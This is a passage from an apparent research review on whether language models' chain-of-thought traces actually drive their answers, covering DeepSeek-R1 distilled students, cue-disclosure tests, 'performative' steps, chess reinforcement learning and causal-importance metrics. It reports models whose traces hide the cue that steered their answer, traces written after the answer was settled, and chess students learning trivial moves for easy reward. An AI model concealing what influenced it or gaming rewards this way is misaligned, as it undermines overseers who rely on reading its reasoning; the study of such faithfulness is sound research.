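Rationalization also helped in this experiment, whereas Lee and colleagues found losses. It provided traces for 3,671 questions instead of 1,466. The task may also suit rationalization better than maths does. The prompt contains the facts that justify the answer, so a student without the hint can still find them, whereas a maths problem doesn't come with its derivation.

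The benefit of suiting a trace to the student may even outweigh the disadvantage of writing it after the answer is known. In *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026), a Qwen model wrote traces for 5,000 coding examples whose answers came from Anthropic's Fable 5, and it could see those answers as it wrote. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on these traces solved 68.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval+ and 59.5% of those in MBPP+. When trained on Fable 5's own traces with the same answers, it solved 64.6% and 52.4%.

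Wang suspects that the student learns more easily from the style of its own model family. But the compared traces differ in writer and style as well as in whether the writer saw the answer, so the comparison does not show that seeing the answer is harmless. Each result comes from a single run, and Wang offers the traces through a data service. The HumanEval+ score of the student trained on Fable 5's traces also fell from 66% to 34% partway through training before recovering.

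Neither Wang nor Li and colleagues tested whether the trained student's answers depend on its traces. The untrained reader in Li and colleagues' method comes closest, but it also sees the question and the evidence, so it might have answered without the trace. The method selects the trace that makes the right answer most probable, which is close to choosing a high probabilistic score, and Peng and colleagues treat a high score as a possible sign of leakage. A trace that gives the answer away would do well on both measures. Li and colleagues therefore discard rewrites that state the answer outright, but a subtler hint could survive.

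## The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models: do they use the reasoning they copied?

DeepSeek released six students of R1 with open weights, built on Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It trained them with SFT and no reinforcement learning, so researchers can use them to study the effects of copying by itself. Researchers have tested whether the models' answers depend on their reasoning traces.

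### How often the trace changes the answer

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared three of these students with three instruction-tuned models (ordinary chat models) and two reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. They used multiple-choice questions from five datasets: common sense (CommonsenseQA), questions that combine several facts (StrategyQA), puzzles told as stories (MuSR), the American law-school admission test (LSAT) and graduate-level science (GPQA). They chose most of these datasets because earlier work had found that traces barely improve accuracy on them.

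Each model first answered without a reasoning trace, then wrote a trace and gave a final answer. The experimenters fed the trace back to the model one step at a time, asked for an answer after each step, and recorded the probability of its final answer. The distilled models changed their first answer in 65% of cases on average, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. On StrategyQA, the instruction-tuned model's confidence in its final answer stayed almost flat. The distilled models' confidence rose clearly on most tasks, often with a sharp jump at or near the last step.

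The result fits the toy account of teacher forcing better, in which a student learns to rely on the trace because the teacher's trace always leads to the answer. If the copied reasoning had no effect on their answers, the students would mostly keep their first answers and their confidence would hardly change. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest two other reasons why the students use the reasoning. The students may have learned general procedures from R1's traces, and nobody had afterwards trained them to write reasoning that people like to read.

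But the 65% is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the first answers were. The table shows accuracy without and with a trace for the 32-billion-parameter model of each kind, from the same family as the three models.

| Accuracy in %, without → with a trace | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 87 → 86 | 84 → 87 | 19 → 86 |
| StrategyQA | 69 → 78 | 73 → 81 | 47 → 78 |
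| LSAT, reading | 87 → 82 | 85 → 90 | 86 → 86 |
| LSAT, analytical | 34 → 36 | 40 → 93 | 37 → 80 |
| GPQA | 36 → 47 | 40 → 64 | 38 → 61 |

CommonsenseQA has five options, so the distilled model's 19% is about what guessing would give, as is the 20% that the other two distilled models scored. If a model guesses its first answer at random, its final answer will differ about 80% of the time, no matter how it chooses the final one. Much of the 65% could therefore come from poor first answers.

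The student often got these questions wrong when asked to answer immediately, more likely because it was used to writing a long trace first than because it lacked the knowledge. The instruction-tuned model from the same family got 87% of them right without a trace, and the student itself got 86% of the LSAT reading questions right that way. If habit is the cause, the student would depend on having some trace in order to answer, but it might not need the inferences in it.

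The distilled models were also less certain before the trace, which left their confidence more room to rise. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured how evenly the models spread probability over the answer options, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for an even spread. On CommonsenseQA, the distilled models averaged 0.59 before the trace, while the other two groups averaged 0.14 and 0.13.

The last two rows of the table are better evidence that the copied reasoning helps the distilled models. On the analytical LSAT questions, a trace added two points to the instruction-tuned model's score and 43 to the distilled model's. An inability to answer directly cannot explain this difference, because all three models scored about the same without a trace. The 7-billion-parameter student gained 28 points on these questions, while its instruction-tuned counterpart lost one. Reasoning therefore helps these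 students a great deal on some tasks where it generally helps little.

Those rows also show why the 24% for reasoning models does not mean their traces have no effect on their answers. QwQ-32B gained 53 points on the analytical questions, and its average change rate is low because it could already answer many of the others correctly without a trace. Cox and colleagues tested another reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, and found the answer harder to decode before the trace than in their chat models on three of four tasks. Pushing its activations towards the other answer hardly ever changed the result.

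### Reading the steps or only the conclusion

The late jump in confidence could mean that the student needed the whole trace, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues think, but a student that used only a closing line such as "so the answer is B" would produce the same jump. This second explanation is a serious possibility because, in the HotpotQA experiment, replacing the answer stated in a trace did far more damage than deleting a step.

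The jump might also come from the method, if a student answers badly whenever someone interrupts it. Boppana and colleagues found signs of this when they tested the distilled Qwen models on MMLU. As the trace went on, their probes predicted the final answer from the activations more accurately, while the answers the models gave when interrupted did not improve. Forced answers can therefore miss information the model already has. But probe accuracy also rose late in the students. For the 7B, 14B and 32B models, it stayed flat for much of the trace and then climbed, and for the 1.5B model it began near chance and climbed in the second half. R1's own answer could be decoded much earlier. The late rise in the students is probably real, though it could still come from the point at which the trace states its conclusion.

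Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, tested directly whether the answer depends on the reasoning trace's conclusion. They used three distilled models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and pairs of questions, such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. They ran each model on both questions, then copied its activations at one token of the trace's concluding phrase from one run into the other. This technique, called activation patching, changes the information later tokens can get from that position without changing the text.

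Patching the token that named the answer had an effect of up to about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model favors the other answer as strongly as it did in the other run. The effect was larger when the trace and the answer used the same formatting around the number, which suggests that the model was partly copying. The experiment shows that these students use the stated conclusion, but it can't show whether they also use the steps, because the traces for the two questions differed too much to line up anything except the closing phrases.

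They also measured how much the traces help on MATH-500. To suppress the trace, they filled in a sentence saying that the model had finished thinking. The distilled models were about 10 points more accurate with their traces than without, and the full R1 was about 5 points more accurate. The models may depend on their traces more than these differences suggest, because the prompt still included an instruction to reason step by step and the models could do some of that reasoning in the answer itself.

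The best sign that individual steps matter comes from *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which scores how necessary each step is to the answer. Two models listed as DeepSeek-R1 with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored 91% and 93% on grade-school maths, and 40% and 36% on judging whether a film review is positive. General-purpose models scored below 18%. The paper attributes the high scores to reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek released R1 in those two sizes only as distilled students, which were trained only to copy traces from a teacher shaped by reinforcement learning. If the scores are right, they are evidence that SFT can pass on a strong dependence on the steps, at least on easy maths.

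Even when a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace, many steps in the trace can have little effect on the answer. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025) estimates the effect of each step in eleven models and finds that steps with a real influence alternate with steps that have almost none. Removing the half of the steps with the lowest estimated effects left performance largely intact.

### Influence without disclosure

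Lewis-Lim and colleagues also planted cues that favoured a randomly chosen option. One was a Stanford professor's opinion, and the other was a block of formatting code above the question with a field that gave the "answer". They kept the cases where the model switched to the suggested option, and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the trace attributed the choice to the cue or only mentioned it.

After a correction for random switches, the instruction-tuned models disclosed the cue in at most 11% of cases and the reasoning models in 33% to 72%. The distilled models fell in between, but their rates depended heavily on the cue. The distilled 7B Qwen model disclosed the professor cue in 42% of cases on CommonsenseQA and 46% on GPQA, but disclosed the hidden answer field in 2% and 0%.

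In the two smaller distilled models, confidence in the answer suggested by a cue often began low and rose during the trace, even in traces with no acknowledgment of the cue's influence. Such traces would be expected to be post-hoc, with the cue fixing the answer before the trace began and confidence high from the start. Instead, the trace seems to have led the model to the suggested answer through an argument that omitted the reason for choosing it. Confidence followed similar curves in traces that did include an acknowledgment. The reasoning models showed the opposite pattern. On GPQA, QwQ-32B's confidence in the suggested answer was high before the trace began and stayed high, even in traces with an open acknowledgment of the cue's influence.

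A distilled model can therefore disclose a cue in a trace it doesn't use, or use a trace that conceals the cue, so its disclosure rate is a poor guide to whether it uses its trace. The evidence that concealing traces steered the answer is open to question, though. The clearest published example is the 7B student on CommonsenseQA, which scored at chance on that dataset when it had to answer without a trace. Its low initial confidence may again reflect trouble with answering immediately, and the cue may already have determined the answer internally. An experimenter could check by leaving the cue in the prompt and replacing the trace with dots, as Zaman and Srivastava did with other models.

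### Writing that continues after the answer is settled

A model can use the first part of a trace to find its answer and then keep writing. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common this is in nine open models on seven benchmarks. Three of the models were R1 students with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, three were Qwen2.5 chat models of the same sizes, and the other three came from the Llama, Qwen3.5 and Gemma families.

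They used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to activations from earlier layers to see which token those layers would predict. At the end of each step, they measured the probability of the correct answer this way and counted the answer as settled if that probability exceeded 0.3. They then checked whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

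They sorted the disagreements into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0% of 168,302 detections, was what they call a confabulated step, in which the two signals disagree and the probability changes by less than 0.02. They interpret these steps as text written after the answer had settled. The 58.0% is a share of the detected mismatches, not of all steps. Confabulated steps made up an average of 30.9% of all steps in a set of 314 responses, which included only responses with at least one such step.

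Even that figure is uncertain, because the lens detects only the correct answer and so misses a model that has settled on a wrong one. It can also lag behind the reasoning. In one trace from Qwen2.5-14B, a step proves that a sum is at least 16 while the probability of 16 is still zero. The probability reaches 1 only at the next step, which states that 16 is the minimum. The lens seems to have detected when the model wrote the answer rather than when it found it.

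The "confabulated" label may also cover steps other than those written after the model had decided on its answer. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from responses in which the lens had not detected the answer two or more steps before the text stated it. This is hard to reconcile with the model writing at length after a silent decision, unless the text matcher missed the point at which many of those responses gave their answers. Li and colleagues also report that the settled answer never changed during such steps in the 314 responses, and argue that real checking would sometimes have changed it. But they selected these steps for a nearly constant probability, which largely guarantees that result.

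Their interventions are more informative. In 1,733 responses where this was the only type of mismatch, they replaced one such step with text from a different problem and had the model answer. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, indistinguishable from no effect. Replacing a neighbouring step or a random one lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The chosen steps were thus less important than others, but most single steps of any kind could be replaced without changing the outcome. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented words, replacing a supposedly idle step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

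In a second test, they cut the trace at one of these steps and had the model answer from there. Its accuracy was 2.8 points higher than when they cut one or two steps away. The advantage was about 8 points on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and absent on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. Late writing seems to be common on problems with short, easily settled answers, but they found no sign with this method that the writing goes unused on hard calculations. A safety monitor that reads the text cannot directly tell the two cases apart.

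### Matched pairs of three sizes

Li and colleagues also compared each R1 student with the Qwen2.5 chat model of the same size to see what distillation had changed. The figures below show the average share of steps, across the benchmarks, on which the lens and the text agreed.

| | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 chat model (%) | 72.4 | 50.1 | 66.3 |
| R1-distilled model (%) | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.7 |
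| Difference in points | −0.5 | +5.6 | −10.6 |
| Difference without MMLU-Pro | −1.0 | +5.7 | −1.2 |

Distillation appears to leave agreement unchanged in the smallest pair, improve it in the middle pair (14B) and reduce it in the largest (32B). This pattern is fragile because the gain and the loss each depend largely on one benchmark. Nearly all of the loss comes from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where agreement fell from 89.7% to 23.1%. Across the nine models, agreement on MMLU-Pro was either around 90% or between 13% and 25%, and it did not follow model size or training. Differences in answer format could produce such a split more easily than differences in reasoning. The gain depends on a benchmark that tests tracking swapped objects, and without it the difference is 0.1 points.

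The types of mismatch changed more. Between the two 32B models, confabulated steps fell from 57.6% of detections to 37.4%, while contradictions, where the lens and the text confidently disagree, rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. But the number of confabulated steps hardly changed, from 10,096 to 9,674. Their share fell mainly because the distilled model had six times as many contradictions. By this measure, the distilled model did not write much less after its answer was settled.

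The 7B pairs are also less closely matched than their sizes suggest, because DeepSeek built the 7B student on a maths-specialised version of Qwen2.5, while the comparison uses the general version.

### Whether students copy the teacher's effort

A student could depend on its trace and still be bad at judging how much reasoning a problem needs. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this skill. The first Chinese phrase in the title refers to a man who tried to copy the elegant walk of the people of Handan, failed, and forgot how he used to walk. The second describes a student who surpasses the teacher.

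Hu and colleagues tested 14 models: R1, DeepSeek-V3, all six distilled students, and six instruction-tuned models that represented the students before distillation. The problems ranged from arithmetic and syllogisms to intuitive judgements about causes, and earlier research had timed people solving them. Hu and colleagues correlated the length of each model's reasoning with those times. A high correlation means that the model writes more on the problems that take people longer.

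| Average | R1 | Distilled students | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human solving times | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Correlation with R1's pattern of effort | – | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy (%) | 97.2 | 90.0 | 85.7 |

The students wrote about as much as R1 overall, but on this evidence they did not copy how R1 varies its length from problem to problem. Their pattern of effort was no closer to R1's than that of models not trained on its traces. The slightly lower similarity (0.32 against 0.39) could be chance (p = 0.09). There is stronger evidence that the students' correlation with human times fell.

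Hu and colleagues explain this with what they call a linear inflation law, by which a student multiplies the length of its earlier responses by about 2.44 regardless of difficulty. This cannot be true of individual problems if the correlation also fell. They correlated the logarithms of the lengths, and for a length *C*,

$$\log(2.44\,C) = \log 2.44 + \log C.$$

Multiplying every length by the same number adds a constant to every logarithm, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The factor of 2.44 comes from averages of tokens divided by accuracy, so it measures how much less efficient the students are overall. Since the correlation dropped, the lengths must have changed by different factors on different problems.

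Some of that unevenness may come from how Hu and colleagues generated the responses. They always took the most probable next token, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues note that DeepSeek recommends some randomness for these students to prevent endless repetition. A few responses stuck in a loop would weaken the correlation but provide little evidence about how the student judges difficulty.

The verdict of "mimicry" is based entirely on the length of the students' reasoning. The students were more accurate than the instruction-tuned models on average, most clearly on syllogisms, where they scored 96.4% against 83.9%. Hu and colleagues did not remove or alter any trace, so their results are compatible with students that write more than they need to but still take their answers from what they write.

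## Chess: reinforcement learning after training on moves or on lines of play

DeepSeek trained its distilled students by imitation alone. *Reasoning Through Chess* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) added reinforcement learning after imitation and compared a model's traces before and after. The student learned to choose much better moves, but after one kind of imitation its written reasoning no longer had any visible connection to the moves it played.

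Chess suits such an experiment because engines, chess programs far stronger than any human player, can grade every legal move. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, initially named a legal move in only 8% of positions.

### Training on moves and on lines

For the Best Move dataset, the student gets a board and must answer with the best move, without reasoning first. It writes a move as two squares, so f4g2 moves the piece on f4 to g2. For the Best Line dataset, it must give the next four to six half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), assuming both sides play as well as possible. The line ends with the resulting change in the engine's evaluation, in hundredths of a pawn. One target is "e8c8 f3d2 h5g6 d1e1 g6c2 d2c4" followed by −21, which means the engine's evaluation of the player's position falls by about a fifth of a pawn.

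Neither dataset contains any reasoning in words. For the main runs, Dionisopoulos and colleagues added small amounts of other data, including traces from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that had led to good answers. They wanted these traces to teach the student how to lay out its reasoning.

Maverick was a weak teacher, however. It picked the best of five moves 27% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 9% of the answers and guessed another 18% correctly, so two-thirds of its right answers were luck. One trace that passed the filter places the black king on e7 instead of f7 and discusses moving a pawn from g7, which is empty, before recommending a legal knight move. A student can learn from such traces to write about a position and then name a move, but it can hardly learn how the writing should lead to the move.

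### Rewarding the answer

The reinforcement learning stage mixed four tasks in equal shares:

- Play a move, with no list of options. The score is the move's rank among all legal moves according to the engine, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.
- Pick the best of five moves.
- Pick the worst of five moves.
- List every legal move for one piece. The score is the number of moves that appear in both the student's list and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either.

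As usual in RLVR, the reward depended only on the answer. The student made eight attempts at each problem, and the training algorithm compared each attempt's reward *R* with the average of the eight:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} R_j.$$

If *A* is positive, training makes every token of that attempt more likely, in the reasoning as well as the move. If the student would play the same move whatever it had written first, the rewards don't depend on the content of the traces, and over many attempts the updates to the reasoning roughly cancel out. Dionisopoulos and colleagues also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the SFT model. Training therefore doesn't penalize a trace for becoming incoherent if the trace does not affect the move.

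### Similar strength, different traces

The main runs used 60 million tokens of SFT data and about 16,000 reinforcement learning problems. A third student trained on the Best Move mixture and then on the Best Line mixture. In the table, the score before each arrow is after SFT and the score following it is after reinforcement learning. The last column gives scores for OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b for comparison.

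| | Best Move | Best Line | Both in turn | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves played that were legal (%) | 55 → 98 | 52 → 93 | 54 → 98 | 94 |
| Average rank of the legal ones | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.58 → 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Best of five (%) | 29 → 60 | 28 → 57 | 31 → 62 | 57 |
| Worst of five (%) | 33 → 58 | 33 → 62 | 31 → 64 | 79 |
| Lists of legal moves (overlap) | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.47 → 0.75 | 0.52 → 0.87 | 0.96 |
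| Moves mentioned in traces that were legal (%) | 48 → 83 | 48 → 88 | 47 → 90 | 70 |
| Judge's average rating of the reasoning | 5.0 → 2.2 | 4.9 → 5.1 | 5.1 → 4.8 | 7.0 |

Dionisopoulos and colleagues call the Best Move and Best Line students comparable in strength. That is fair for the multiple-choice tasks, where differences of three or four points on 400 problems could be due to chance. But the Best Move student was clearly better at finding a move without a list to choose from, although its reward rose less steadily during training. Neither became a strong player by ordinary standards. Even the student trained on both did badly in full games against OpenAI's o3, perhaps because the training data contained few openings.

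For the last row, a language-model judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated traces from 1 to 10 for effectiveness, efficiency and faithfulness. Faithfulness here means that the final answer agrees with the reasoning. This is closest to the part of validity that concerns whether the steps support the answer, and it measures neither dependence nor disclosure. Dionisopoulos and colleagues plot the faithfulness ratings but give only the average of the three ratings as a number. Because no rating can be lower than 1, an average of 2.2 means that the Best Move student's faithfulness was below 5. The Best Line student's average of 5.1 puts no useful limit on its faithfulness, but Dionisopoulos and colleagues report that it was largely maintained.

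The paper includes one trace from the Best Move student that the judge scored 1 out of 10. The student writes that the king could safely go to f2, then that king moves need care, before turning to the rooks and suggesting that activating them is an option. It then opens a second block of reasoning, leaves it empty, and answers b2b3, a pawn move it has not mentioned.

The judge's ratings are only a rough measure. Its faithfulness ratings correlated at 0.68 and 0.43 with those of two of the researchers, and its other ratings at between 0.24 and 0.41. It was told to ignore factual errors, which is why the untrained Qwen model got 6.3 although only 12% of the moves in its traces were legal. Ratings also changed between versions of the study. In a 2025 preprint, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data in Sequential Domains*, a smaller student trained on explanations of engine lines averaged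 6.1 after reinforcement learning, and the preprint listed that dataset among those that keep reasoning faithful. The final version gives the same student 2.4, although its chess scores are unchanged. The contrast between the two main students appears in both versions, and their ratings in the preprint were 2.2 and 5.3.

### Fewer false moves in traces that do not matter

Reinforcement learning made the traces more accurate about the board, even though nothing rewarded that accuracy. Dionisopoulos and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick list the moves and pieces mentioned in each trace, then checked them with an engine. The share of mentioned moves that were legal rose in every run. It rose just as much for the Best Move student, whose reasoning no longer matched its answers.

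This is odd if the student ignores its traces, since the reward should then not affect them. One possible reason is that the same weights produce the moves in the trace and the move in the answer, so training that makes one legal also helps make the other legal. A trace can also score well by mentioning few moves. The trace about the king and rooks names a single destination square, and a trace whose only move is legal scores 100%. A reader who checked the Best Move student's claims against the board would have found its reasoning more reliable after reinforcement learning, even though it had become a worse guide to what the student would play.

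### Correct search traces that did not help

Before the main runs, Dionisopoulos and colleagues compared their datasets in smaller runs, with 15 million tokens of SFT and about 8,000 reinforcement learning problems. They counted pawn moves at the edge of the board and back-and-forth moves by kings and rooks as trivial, because some student models had learned to play them for an easy reward.

| Main SFT data | Legal moves (%) | Average rank | Trivial moves (%) | Judge's rating |
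|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maverick's traces | 73 | 0.60 | 48 | 4.4 → 3.9 |
| Questions about the board | 72 | 0.54 | 40 | 4.2 → 3.9 |
| Explanations of engine lines | 71 | 0.54 | 42 | 4.3 → 2.4 |
| Verbalized search | 67 | 0.53 | 46 | 4.4 → 2.3 |
| Best Move | 93 | 0.71 | 31 | 4.6 → 2.1 |
| Best Line | 85 | 0.63 | 64 | 4.2 → 2.4 |
| Best Move with other data | 90 | 0.71 | 14 | 4.7 → 2.4 |
| Best Line with other data | 89 | 0.64 | 32 | 4.7 → 3.1 |

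The verbalized search data looks like the best reasoning in the study. A program used Stockfish, a leading engine, to explore several moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, and then described the search in English. In one trace, White considers moving the queen to e1. Black has two replies, which leave White's position worth −56 and −38. Black would choose the reply that is worse for White, so the queen move is worth −56. The program abandons a knight capture at −464, scores a rook move to e1 at +4, and recommends the rook move. Dropping a line once it looks bad enough is called pruning, and the full method is called alpha-beta search.

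Dionisopoulos and colleagues built these traces to be free of factual errors, but training on them produced a weaker player than training on Maverick's error-prone traces. The student can learn to write "If the opponent played optimally", but to work out the −56, it would have to match Stockfish's calculation within a few tokens.

To see what such data teaches, they fine-tuned a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 4 million tokens from each dataset and recorded the probability it gave to each token of held-out examples. They counted a token as trivial to predict if its probability was above 0.995, because further training on such a token teaches almost nothing. In their printed example of verbalized search, many tokens were trivial, often because they belonged to stock phrases. Some of the harder tokens were no more useful, because they depended on the program's random choice between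 phrases. A developer who tracked only the average loss could see it fall while the moves that matter stayed hard to predict.

The harm was limited, though. The search student did about as well as the student trained on Maverick's traces at picking the best and worst of five moves, and better at listing legal moves (0.58 against 0.44). It did worse when it had to find a move itself, and only 45% of the moves in its traces were legal, against 57% in the other student's.

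Stock phrases are only part of the explanation, because the student trained on questions about the board did no better at finding moves, even though the answers were just a word or a number. Dionisopoulos and colleagues conclude that training tokens need to be difficult as well as dense. Alternatively, the search student may have learned to make up valuations, like the student that writes a plausible product without multiplying, which left reinforcement learning little to build on. Training on the same searches without the English would help to distinguish the two explanations.

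A different chess experiment comes close to that. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and then on search traces written entirely in chess moves. Another pretrained model of the same kind had proposed the lines in each trace, so they resembled play the student already knew, and they always included the correct line. The larger models were more likely to solve a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts when trained on these traces than when trained on the solutions alone, especially if the puzzle was hard. Learning to imitate written-out search can therefore help a model. But Shen and colleagues changed the notation, the source of the lines and the student's knowledge of chess together, so their result does not show which change made the difference.

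### Hidden skill and other explanations

Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the Best Move student had strong hidden chess skill but reasoned poorly in words. It may have chosen a move internally and then tried to rationalize it. They think that the Best Line student learned how positions change and what they are worth, so it could reason about moves in its traces.

A model can play chess well without written reasoning. Dionisopoulos and colleagues note that a transformer with 270 million parameters has played at grandmaster level without search. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, describes work on the neural network in the engine Leela Chess Zero, where activations associated with future moves affect the current choice and a probe can recover the best move two turns ahead. Reinforcement learning can also improve play when the intermediate reasoning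 is not text. In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a model that reasoned in internal states made legal moves 61% of the time after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% for one that reasoned in words. Neither got better at finding a chess engine's top move, which both did about 10% of the time.

The rationalizing part of the explanation fits the printed example badly. If the student had settled on b2b3 and then written a trace to justify it, it would presumably have written something in favour of b2b3, and the judge would have rated the trace as consistent. The student wrote about other pieces instead, so its trace looks decorative rather than like an argument for a decision already made.

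The hidden skill is plausible but unmeasured. If the student could choose moves better directly than by following its poor prose, reinforcement learning would favour ignoring the prose, as in the comparison between using and ignoring a written product. Confirming this would require measuring how well each student played without a trace, before and after reinforcement learning, but the published scores are for moves played after a trace.

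Best Line also teaches the student to choose a move directly, because the first move of the best line is the best move. But a move takes about four tokens and a whole line several times as many, so the Best Move data covers far more positions in the same number of tokens and gives more practice at choosing. The Best Move student may simply have become better at choosing directly, which would also explain why it was better at finding moves.

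The hidden-skill account fits the smaller runs less well. The judge's rating of the reasoning fell in all of them, even with Best Line data. It fell to 2.3 and 2.4 for the students trained on verbalized search and on explanations of lines. Those students' legal moves ranked little better than random ones, so strong hidden skill cannot explain the drop. Lower ratings seem to be the normal result of this reinforcement learning, and it remains to be explained why the two larger students trained on Best Line data avoided them.

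A better understanding of how positions change could be the reason, but the evidence is mixed. On unfamiliar checkmate puzzles, the main Best Line student solved 8.5% after reinforcement learning, and the Best Move student solved 5.3%. On new questions about the board, the Best Move student scored 71% and the Best Line student 65%. A simpler explanation is that Best Line gives the student practice in writing sequences whose endings depend on what came before, since each line ends with a valuation that follows from the moves. That habit might carry over to the student's prose even if its understanding of chess hasn't improved.

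Chance is also hard to rule out, because the main comparison uses one run of each kind with one base model, and the Best Move run was the less stable of the two. The empty second block of reasoning in the printed trace looks as much like a formatting failure as a sign of a hidden plan.

The study also reveals more about the student that failed than about the one that did well. When a trace recommends activating the rooks and the student moves a pawn, the trace's conclusion evidently did not decide the move. When the two agree, the reasoning may still be post-hoc. Chess allows a more objective check than a judge's rating, and *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) breaks traces into individual claims that can be verified against the position. But a post-hoc trace could pass that check too. Dionisopoulos and colleagues did not edit the traces to test whether the moves depended on them,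 as researchers have done for models trained with RLVR on other puzzles.

The Best Move student learned mostly from answers, and its reasoning came from a small share of training data written by a teacher that could barely play. It is therefore also not a pure case of copying reasoning that is too advanced for the student. The result shows that reinforcement learning can greatly improve answers without a matching improvement in reasoning copied this way, but not that the same would happen to a student trained mainly on good explanations.

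### Predicting the result before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so Dionisopoulos and colleagues also looked for measurements after SFT that predicted a student's final chess scores. Three were statistically significant predictors: the student's average score on the four tasks, the share of legal moves in its traces, and the judge's rating of its reasoning.

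The comparison included only about a dozen students. The three from the largest runs had the highest ratings after SFT and the highest final scores, but they had also received at least four times as much SFT data and twice as many reinforcement learning problems as the others. More training may therefore explain part of the apparent link between good early reasoning and later strength.

Work in mathematics also gives reason for caution. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang et al., 2026) found that training only on short examples can raise scores after SFT but often leads to worse results after reinforcement learning. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* likewise reports that higher accuracy before RLVR does not necessarily mean higher accuracy after it.

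None of the three measurements predicted a problem with the reasoning. After SFT, the main Best Move and Best Line students had ratings of 5.0 and 4.9, the same share of legal moves in their traces, and nearly equal scores on every task.

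## Forty puzzle tasks: how many expert traces make the reasoning count

Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that a chess student's written reasoning can stop matching its moves during reinforcement learning, but they did not test whether the moves depended on the reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of dependence on 40 kinds of puzzle in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. With reinforcement learning alone, the reasoning often had little or no effect on the student's answers. When the student had first copied a few dozen traces from a stronger model, its answers depended much more on its reasoning.

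### How much the answer depends on the trace

Their measure of dependence, Causal Importance of Reasoning, refines the early-answering test that Lanham and colleagues introduced. That test records whether a shortened trace changes the answer, while causal importance records how much it changes the answer's probability. Suppose a model reads a question *q*, writes a trace of *T* tokens and gives the answer *y*. Let *p*ₖ be the probability it gives to *y* after only the first *k* tokens of the trace, and *p*_T the probability after the whole trace. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two are:

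$$\mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T) = H\!\left(\frac{p_k+p_T}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_k)+H(p_T)}{2}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

Causal importance is the average of this over every point at which one could cut the trace:

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

In an invented example, two models each write a trace of four tokens and end up 90% sure of their answer.

| Tokens kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
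|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: probability of its answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | |
| Model A: divergence | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Model B: probability of its answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| Model B: divergence | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |

Model B would have given the same answer with almost no trace. The table uses base-2 logarithms, so the highest possible score is 1; with natural logarithms it would be 0.69. Yu and colleagues do not state which they used, so their scores are easier to compare with each other than to interpret on their own.

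The causal importance score also depends on when the answer becomes clear. If model A's probability jumped from 0.1 to 0.9 a quarter of the way through a long trace, and the model spent the rest checking its work, the score would be 0.13. If the jump came at the very end, the score would be about 0.53, even though the model may need its calculation equally in both cases. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) makes a related distinction between cutting a trace short, which shows whether the beginning is enough, and deleting one step alone, which is needed to find out whether that step is necessary.

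A high score can also be misleading, because a model that ignores every step and copies its answer from the last line of the trace would score close to the maximum.

### Whether the trace is enough for another reader

The other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning, concerns what the trace contains. Yu and colleagues delete any exact copy of the answer from the trace, which leaves a cleaned trace *t*′. They then have another model, the verifier, follow the trace to an answer, once with the question in view and once without it. The score depends on whether the verifier's two answers agree. With *v*(*q*, *t*′) for its answer when it sees the question and *v*(*t*′) for its answer when it does not,

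$$\mathrm{SR} = 1 \ \text{ when } v(q,t') = v(t'), \quad \text{and } \mathrm{SR} = 0 \ \text{ when they differ.}$$

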